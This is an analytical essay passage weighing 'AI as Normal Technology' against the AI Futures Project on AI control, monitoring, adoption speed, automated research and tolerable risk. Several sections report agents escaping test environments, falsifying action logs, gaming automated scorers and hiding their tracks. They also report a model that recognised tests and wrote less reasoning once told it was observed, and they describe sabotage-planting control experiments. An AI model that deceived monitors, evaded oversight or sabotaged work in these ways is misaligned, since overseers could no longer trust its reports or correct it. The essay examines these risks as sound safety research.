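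Kapoor and Narayanan also reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They would identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each. This gives governments something definite to do, but it protects people only against the risks that someone has identified. AISI's staff test dangerous AI for a living, and even they had not anticipated that agents with internet access would use it against real people.

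Kapoor and Narayanan admit in the essay that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, before anyone deploys them widely.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in 2025 by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, had made the related criticism that the most aggressive users of AI would determine how fast it spread. It argued that AI companies, which are lightly regulated and very skilled with their own models, would be among the first to rely on them. On this argument, the careful hospital that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind was a poor guide to how an AI laboratory would behave.

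They also admit that they underplayed *jaggedness*, the unevenness of AI's abilities across different kinds of task, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as cybersecurity. One likely reason for this speed is that an agent can find out within seconds whether an attack on a computer has worked, while a self-driving car has no such quick and harmless way to learn from its mistakes.

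These admissions make the adaptation view more conditional but don't refute it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected commercial pressure to make companies careful. They now want law and organisational standards to get companies out of the habit of moving fast and breaking things.

### Whether dangerous agents will go on being noticed

Kapoor and Narayanan think that much of their framework has survived, especially the continuity hypothesis, according to which visible warnings will come before any grave harm. They point out that the rogue agents became widely known while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. Even these fairly small harms provoked a fierce public reaction, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work.

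According to The Decoder, a METR report of May 2026 had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some escaped from test environments, some invented results and some tried to cover their tracks. In July the agents showed a strong interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. This is evidence against the expectation that the first sign of trouble would come from a system clever enough to succeed.

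The fact that people caught clumsy agents in 2026 is much weaker evidence about what more capable agents will do. Someone who thinks dangerous behaviour will stay visible however capable agents become would have expected this, and so would someone who thinks it will stay visible only while agents are clumsy. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it was more likely under one than the other. This one was about equally likely under both, so it barely changes the odds.

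The count of known incidents also leaves out any that nobody noticed. AISI is now rechecking past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. The behaviour at OpenAI went undetected for about two months even though it was clumsy, so people can fail to notice a detectable failure in time. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and that people learned in August how much worse the events had been.

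Some evidence on more capable systems is already discouraging. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. After they told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. These findings don't prove that Astra hides bad intentions, but they do mean that researchers can now infer less from good behaviour in a test.

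Investigators increasingly need AI to find out what AI has done. Mother Jones reports that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because they did not have time to read everything themselves. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

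Kapoor and Narayanan's point about jaggedness raises another problem for the continuity hypothesis. If AI can improve much faster in one field than they had expected, there may be only a short period when agents are dangerous enough to attract attention but still clumsy enough to get caught. The hypothesis could then be true of AI in general but fail in the field where it matters most.

For the continuity hypothesis, Kapoor and Narayanan refer readers to *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Cotra and Narayanan soon after "AI as Normal Technology" came out. The two discussed what might slow AI down and whether people would see dangerous developments coming. Cotra has since helped investigate the July attack, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* she calls it a major warning shot and possibly the last. The continuity hypothesis predicts warning shots, so Cotra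 and Narayanan agree more about the attack than their conclusions suggest, but they disagree about whether there will be another warning.

### Guarding against a stronger adversary

Kapoor and Narayanan are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest properly. The AI Futures Project agrees only up to a point. It argues that control suits the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and that even mediocre control can buy time to find something better. But ordinary safeguards are designed for adversaries of roughly human ability, so they may fail against a much more capable AI.

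The AI Futures Project borrows a distinction from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided computer users into those whose enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and those whose enemy isn't. A good password and a little care with email will probably protect the second group, but no password will protect the first. An intelligence service with enemies like Mossad also worries a great deal about whether its own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment. The project would therefore rather make sure that a superintelligence has no wish to harm people than rely on better security to stop it.

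The comparison is persuasive if AI becomes as superior to its guards as the AI Futures Project expects, but it doesn't show that this will happen. It also supports control more than the organisation acknowledges. Intelligence services check their employees' loyalty and still restrict what each can see, because the checks sometimes fail. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994 and passed two lie-detector tests during that time. Developers who thought they had aligned a powerful AI could be wrong in the same way, and they would then need whatever barriers they had kept.

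AI developers also have advantages that spy-catchers lack. They can run the same agent a thousand times in slightly different situations, read at least some of its reasoning, and take away its access at any moment. These advantages are considerable today, but they shrink if agents learn to recognise tests or reason without writing anything down.

Some research on control already assumes that the AI is hostile. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt and three colleagues gave programming problems to GPT-4 and had it try to slip hidden flaws into its solutions. They used GPT-3.5, a weaker but trusted model, to check or edit the work, and assumed that people could review only a small part of it. The better arrangements caught considerably more sabotage than simple ones while still getting useful work out of GPT-4. So the AI Futures Project is wrong if it takes control to mean only passwords and spam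 filters. But GPT-4 was only moderately more capable than GPT-3.5, and the experiment doesn't show how large that difference could become before the weaker model stopped being useful as a monitor. The credulous analysis in the Hugging Face investigation suggests that an AI monitor can have trouble even with agents of about its own ability.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Companies today can probably prevent many incidents with known controls, as Kapoor and Narayanan say. Those controls may still fail against a system far more capable than any that exists now. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much to spend now on alignment, which may take many years to solve and can't be put in place quickly if control begins to fail.

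### Observations that would favour each side

Several things that researchers could observe in the next few years would make one of these positions more plausible than the other.

| What to observe | Would suggest that control can keep pace | Would suggest that people cannot rely on control without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents after companies adopt the known controls | They become rarer and milder even as agents improve | Agents get past controls that staff had installed correctly |
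| How incidents come to light | Monitors block an action before it takes effect | An audit uncovers skilful misbehaviour from months earlier |
| Behaviour in tests | Agents behave the same whether or not they can recognise a test | Agents behave better when they can |
| Training against cheating | Agents stop cheating, including on unfamiliar tasks | Agents cheat in ways that are harder to detect |
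| What agents do when people intervene | They stop, and go no further than cheating on their tasks | They treat their supervisors as obstacles, or try to gain lasting power |

A fall in reported incidents would not be enough to decide between them, because agents could be misbehaving less or hiding it better. Researchers can address this by planting misbehaviour themselves, as Greenblatt and his colleagues did with GPT-4. If researchers plant a hundred acts of sabotage and the monitors catch ninety-five, they know that five got through, whereas nobody knows the total for real misbehaviour. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether the monitors were keeping up. The result would still depend on the planted sabotage being as skilful as real sabotage, so researchers would need a model that used its full ability to produce it.

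## Whether there is time to correct mistakes

A monitor that catches an agent's misbehaviour is useful only if people can repair the damage before much more of it happens. Correction works as long as harm grows more slowly than people detect and repair it. Suppose a harm doubles every *d* months, and people need *r* months to notice it, agree on a remedy and apply it. By then the harm has multiplied by 2^(*r*/*d*). If the response takes a year, a harm that doubles every two years grows by about 40 per cent before the remedy arrives, while one that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold. An institution that takes a year to respond could therefore cope easily with the first harm but be useless against the second.

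People who argue about whether AI is moving too fast often mean different speeds: how quickly the best models improve, how quickly people across the economy adopt AI, or how quickly AI laboratories hand over their own research to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the speed of adoption to determine how quickly most harm occurs, so there would still be time to respond even if models improved rapidly. The AI Futures Project expects the laboratories' own use of AI to speed up model improvement until slow adoption elsewhere no longer protects anybody.

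### How long earlier technologies took to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on Paul David's study of electrification, "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). It answered the economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920.

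David attributed the delay to the way factories worked. A steam engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners who bought an electric motor used it to turn the same shafts, which saved them little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one without stopping the rest. But an owner whose steam plant still ran well had no reason to scrap it. Much of the change therefore had to wait until old factories wore out.

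Only part of this explanation applies to AI. Firms still have to learn how to reorganise their work, and that may take as long as it did in 1900. But they don't have to wait for a building to wear out, because their staff can use a chatbot on the computers they already have.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used a much larger sample, estimating when 15 technologies reached 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies arrived sooner, and personal computers and the internet took well under twenty years. These figures measure when a technology first reached a country, and people may take much longer to use it thoroughly. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's general point that use lags far behind invention, but the trend toward faster adoption makes the four decades electricity took a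 doubtful guide to AI.

### How fast AI is spreading now

In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both published that August. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, half of US firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, that will take under three years. Either pace would be faster than electrification, though not a sudden break.

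A firm counts as a user even if only one department has tried AI, so intensity of use also matters. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who ran the survey, later reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that the share of working hours had risen from 4.1 per cent in November 2024 to 5.7 per cent in August 2025.

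That survey also found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which only 20 per cent of adults had adopted three years after it went on sale. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the comparison unfair, since a computer was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try. They think AI may even have spread more slowly, measured by hours of use.

AI's effect on business has been small so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

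The AI Futures Project objects that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon changed retailing. It also mentions press reports, denied by the government, that a chatbot may have supplied the formula for President Trump's 2025 tariffs. If the reports were right, one short session affected world trade. This is a good reason not to judge AI's influence by hours of use alone. But the executives were reporting AI's effects rather than how long people used it, and most of them had seen no effects.

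These figures fit what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted for the economy, but they are less reassuring about harms that don't depend on how many firms have adopted AI, such as an attack by one agent or a laboratory accident.

### The exchange over speed limits

The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor call "speed limits" are strongest where mistakes are dangerous. Their earlier paper listed about fifty ways organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child mistreatment. Most of these organisations still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because testers can't easily foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration often enforce this caution.

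To support its claim that the boldest users set the pace, the AI Futures Project gives examples from outside the laboratories. In July 2025 the social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned. The organisation also cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, usually without any decision by the hospital to adopt it.

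A doctor who asks a chatbot to check her treatment plan still makes the decision, so she is using AI as a tool. But the regulator that would have to approve a hospital's diagnostic software does not control what she types into her phone. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulators, hospitals and courts to catch one another's mistakes, and informal use bypasses at least some of them. Bold users can also help cautious ones by making mistakes early. Grok's outburst embarrassed its owner but did little harm, and other companies could learn from it. So the boldest users reduce the time available to correct mistakes only if their failures also harm other people, as the failures of a badly designed agent on the open internet can.

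The two sides also disagree about why self-driving cars took two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, sometimes after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that development was slow because current AI needs far more data than a person does, and it sees no evidence that this will remain true or that AI can't learn from less data than people need.

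The teenager has an advantage, having spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. More seriously, learning to drive takes less time than proving that a driver is safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it kills people no more often than American drivers do. Learning from less data would not shorten that test, because fatal crashes would still be rare. Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit therefore offers quite robust protection, but only where somebody insists on such proof.

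Their third limit is that researchers have to try a drug or an economic policy on people to learn how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. The AI Futures Project replies that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day, from which a sufficiently efficient system might learn a great deal about people. It might, but it couldn't learn from those conversations what a new tax would do or how patients will be after ten years on a drug. Anthropic expects very rapid progress but accepts this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company thinks even AI capable of designing its own successors couldn't learn a drug's effects over decades without waiting decades, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows.

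These limits are weaker inside the lightly regulated AI laboratories, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that research could slow for other reasons. They cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble displacing old ones in fields that publish more papers. The number of AI papers has been taking less than two years to double, yet most leading models still use the *transformer*, a design from 2017. The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research could become conformist, but doesn't think this will stop the research.

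Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expects no sudden break in the pace of AI research. It compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down. The two sides disagree about how steep the rise will be.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence about how fast AI is advancing comes from the laboratories, which mostly measure their own progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it was handing over a growing share of AI development to AI and that this was speeding up its work. It added that full recursive self-improvement had not happened and was not inevitable.

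In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, with no AI, to AL5, at which AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

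A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. Anthropic measured its own work with its own product, and no outsider has checked the result. Moderate errors in the ratings would not remove such a large rise, but the exact figure of 26 per cent deserves less confidence.

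The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and now take none. The other 74 per cent still has to be done, so the laboratory would work about 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed in this way, Claude would have to do half the work. Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, so the real gain could be larger, but checking its work takes time too. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Both findings can be true, since a company can automate much of its research before its overall pace rises much.

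Cunningham and colleagues, nine researchers at METR and several universities, tried to calculate when this feedback would become strong enough to sustain itself. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers, computer chips or other outside inputs. Automating all research would not guarantee it, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last. Their condition is

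*return to research* × *effect of capability on research* × *effect of efficiency on capability* > 1.

"Efficiency" here means how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each has been tripling every year, which makes the return 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and take the effect of efficiency on capability to be about 6.5. The remaining quantity, how much more productive a one-point gain on the index makes AI research, then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

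Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them that the actual figure has been around 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives about 0.6. There is some feedback, but on these numbers progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

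The threshold is quite sensitive to its assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency improves, including 2.5 times a year for one stage of training the largest models and ten times a year for the whole process. If research effort triples each year as before, the lower estimate raises the threshold to about 18 per cent and the higher one reduces it to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated 9 per cent. The 9 per cent is also uncertain. In one survey technical workers said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the gain from a 2026 model at about four times, and people are often bad at judging such gains. The calculation is most useful for showing what has to be measured, and it's too early to treat its result as a finding.

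Even if acceleration began, it could stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe one model in which AI improves only one of two processes that training requires. If each process uses half of the computing, improving one can at most double efficiency, even if that process no longer needs any computing. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Researchers could also run short of good data, computing for experiments, or the human judgement needed to choose worthwhile experiments.

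Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish *narrow* abilities, which help to improve AI, from *broad* ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. AI could quickly become very good at making code run faster, because a computer can check the result at once, but remain mediocre at managing a hospital. In that case, the AI Futures Project would be right about the laboratories, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about the economy. Even this narrow acceleration could be dangerous, because AI could also quickly become good at breaking into computers, another skill whose results a computer can check at once.

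Fast research also makes errors harder to catch. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. An automatic monitor checked each action before it was taken and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. According to Mint, another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

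The monitoring keeps up with the agents only because software does nearly all of it. People see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and they depend on the software to choose the right one. Safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. The company calls this figure conservative because it excludes work that served safety and capability equally.

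Outside experts disagree about where automated AI research is heading. *When AI Builds AI*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's report on its July 2025 workshop, says some participants saw AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software. The report still calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise" and recommends preparing for it now.

### Whether human ability is near a ceiling

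The time available also depends on how far AI can surpass the people who have to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. In reply, the AI Futures Project cites a partly humorous 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a snake may be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is still larger than either. The example shows that a vague concept can be clear in extreme cases, but not that AI will become an extreme case.

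Narayanan and Kapoor went further and made two testable predictions in April 2025. They think that in most real-world tasks, unlike chess, skilled humans already perform about as well as the world's unpredictability allows. They therefore predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

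The AI Futures Project thinks forecasting is a well-chosen example, because there may be little room for improvement. But it points out that earlier estimates of the limit would have been too low. In 1980 people would have set it at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters", who did better than the pundits, and teams of superforecasters later did better still.

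People and programs answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, a recurring contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. In the summer of 2025, a program from the British company Mantic finished eighth, ahead of most human entrants. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language models on its test, ForecastBench, but that the models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

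Even if a program won the Cup, that would be only partial evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Not all the questions are geopolitical, many entrants are amateurs, and they compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise trained teams. The scoring also rewards frequent updates to forecasts, which a program can make all day.

A short contest can't measure small differences in skill either. Suppose each event in a series has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent every time, and a worse one says 60. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The perfect forecaster's average penalty is 0.21 and the other's is 0.22. Luck affects each score so much that it would take more than 300 questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence,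 and a season of the Cup has a few dozen. A fair test would give trained teams and AI systems several hundred geopolitical questions and define "meaningfully" in advance.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after training against the AI that had beaten them, AI still moved opinions about 4 points further.

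In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude or to a professional canvasser whose firm had raised funds for the charity. Claude raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this sort of test in their 2025 essay. They discussed an earlier study in which people could give up a £20 bonus, and replied that people often donate to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to give 21 pence to a good cause is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade an engineer to disable a safety system and risk her job. The results from Hackenburg and colleagues therefore do not test the exact prediction, but they are evidence against the broader idea behind it, that trained people are already close to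 the limit of persuasion.

They also help to explain why AI won. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers made AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared. Across the experiments, persuasion depended closely on how many checkable claims a speaker made, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from false ones. Speed mattered a great deal in text conversations, at least, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it matters in chess but is irrelevant in most areas.

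When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from about 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A society therefore has plenty of time to recover from the effects of one conversation. Somebody who wanted a lasting effect would have to keep talking to people, which AI makes possible at low cost.

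### What would tell the two futures apart

High benchmark scores don't settle the dispute, because Kokotajlo's group and Narayanan and Kapoor both expected AI to achieve them within a few years. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares benchmarks to false summits, because researchers who reach one find there is further to climb. A Metaculus question defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by answers to exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 per cent chance by 2040, but such exams have the same weakness as the bar exam.

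Once models reach the top of a test, companies also lose a way to judge whether the next model is dangerous. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Because the model had already reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

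Measuring what happens when AI is put to work would be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could also give randomly chosen research teams a better model and compare the teams' results, rather than rely on engineers' impressions. If better models kept producing larger gains without more staff or chips, the AI Futures Project's forecast would look more likely. If the gains shrank, or stayed in coding while productivity elsewhere rose slowly, the evidence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

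These all measure how fast AI is moving, but people also need to know how fast they can respond. In the incidents of 2026, AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing, and OpenAI took about two months. For every incident, companies could record when the behaviour began, when somebody noticed it and when they finished fixing it. Rising capability would be much less alarming if the time taken to notice and fix problems were shrinking at least as fast.

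## How much risk of failure is acceptable

Faster detection and repair would limit the damage from most AI failures, but people can only lower the chance of a failure they cannot recover from. Since no precaution reduces that chance to zero, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept, for how long and in return for what.

### How small yearly risks add up

Yearly risks compound like the risks of successive critical tries. If each year carries an independent chance *p* of a final failure, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A yearly risk of 1 per cent leaves about a 60.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, and a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent leaves about 95.1 per cent. A 99 per cent chance of surviving fifty years requires a yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 5,000.

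When people survive a failure, they can learn from it and reduce the risk of another. If an engine has a 10 per cent chance of exploding each year, and engineers can cut that to 1 per cent by examining the wreckage of the first explosion, they should expect about 1.4 explosions over fifty years, compared with five if they learned nothing. If the first explosion killed everyone, nobody could learn from it, and the 10 per cent annual risk would leave about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving the fifty years.

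People can also reduce the risk of an unrecoverable failure before it happens, through research and the study of near misses. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, they have about an 82 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, and their chance of surviving much longer is almost the same. More than half of the total risk comes in the first decade.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy sets a stricter standard. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast. In its summary, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He is right that nobody could guarantee this, but survival requires only that unrecoverable failures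 become unlikely fast enough, which is still very demanding.

Koçak and colleagues also compared Yampolskiy's argument with LeCun's. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from its failures. So they disagree much more about how large the risk is than about how much risk is acceptable.

### What regulators accept elsewhere

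The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for each reactor is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious core damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radiation. Core damage may harm nobody outside the plant, so the commission accepts a risk ten times as high. The world's reactors have run for more than 20,000 reactor-years. Counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three reactors at Fukushima, serious core damage has occurred roughly once every 4,000 reactor-years. That is over twice the benchmark rate, though only one of the five reactors was American.

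For large airliners, American and European regulators want each kind of system failure that would prevent a safe landing to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for at most one accident from faulty systems per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

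Such calculations depend on their assumptions. Boeing assumed that if faulty software pushed down the nose of its 737 MAX, pilots would quickly counteract it. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the fleet. Regulators can reasonably approve an aircraft that may have an undiscovered fault partly because they can ground the fleet later.

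Britain's Health and Safety Executive has published more general limits. It considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. It also considers an accident that kills fifty or more people intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. A 1 per cent yearly risk of human extinction would expose everyone in the world to a hundred times the limit for members of the public. The limit for an accident that killed everyone would presumably be much lower than the one for fifty deaths.

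These comparisons show how strict regulators are with less serious disasters, but they don't provide a way to check whether an AI system meets the limit. Engineers can test valves and count how often they fail, but nobody has a comparable record for systems that could disempower people.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The acceptable level of risk also depends on what people could learn by waiting. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Waiting has an *option value*, even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because people can still build once they know more about what the area is worth. In "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty", published the same year, Claude Henry showed that planners make irreversible choices too readily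 when they replace uncertain outcomes with their averages, as if they would never learn anything more.

In a small example, a technology brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods but has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, using it in the first period causes harm, and people then stop using it. The harm is 30 in one version, where people recover, and 1,000 in the other, where the loss is permanent.

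| Choice | Recoverable harm of 30 | Permanent harm of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 10 − 3 + 9 = 16 | 10 − 100 + 9 = −81 |
| Wait one period while research reveals whether it is dangerous | 9 | 9 |
| Wait one period, when only use can reveal the danger | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 100 = −90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |

The 9 is the second-period gain of 10 multiplied by the 90 per cent chance that the technology is safe. If the harm is recoverable, people should adopt the technology now, because they lose more by waiting than they save. If the harm is permanent, they should wait, provided they can find out through research whether the technology is dangerous. If they can find out only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, and the best choice is never to adopt it.

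When the harm is between these extremes, the right choice can depend on how people learn about the danger. Suppose the harm is 150. Adopting now is worth 10 − 15 + 9 = 4. If research would reveal the danger, waiting is better because it is still worth 9. If only use would reveal it, waiting is worth −5, so people should adopt now and accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe to keep.

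### Slow adoption and the value of experience

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If that disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The harm is proportional to the technology's abilities, and in the main version of the model it exceeds what the technology produces. People learn about the risk only as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming.

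In this model, a sector should switch only when

*immediate gain* > *chance that a disaster is coming* × *rate at which it would arrive* × *chance of being unable to switch back* × *loss if unable to switch back*.

The sectors where the technology could do least harm should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that would take twenty years to arrive on average. If it happened, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After twenty years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20 per cent to about 8. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about forty years when the new one grows by 2.6 per cent, and almost sixty when it grows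 by 3.8.

There are two reasons why a better technology should, surprisingly, spread more slowly. First, its possible harm grows faster, as its output does. Second, a few years' delay loses little of its large future value, whereas a disaster could destroy much of it. If the possible harm is smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should instead spread faster.

Private firms would adopt faster than this, because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman observe that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A tax based on the damage that firms in each sector ignore would correct this, but setting it would require a lot of information. A simpler rule would let low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keep it out of the most dangerous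 ones until people had more evidence that it was safe.

The model omits some concerns about AI. The technology in the model improves at the same rate even if no sector uses it, so slow adoption does nothing to prevent laboratory accidents. The model also measures damage in the same units as output, which may not make sense for extinction. The forty and sixty years come from illustrative numbers, so they are not a timetable for AI.

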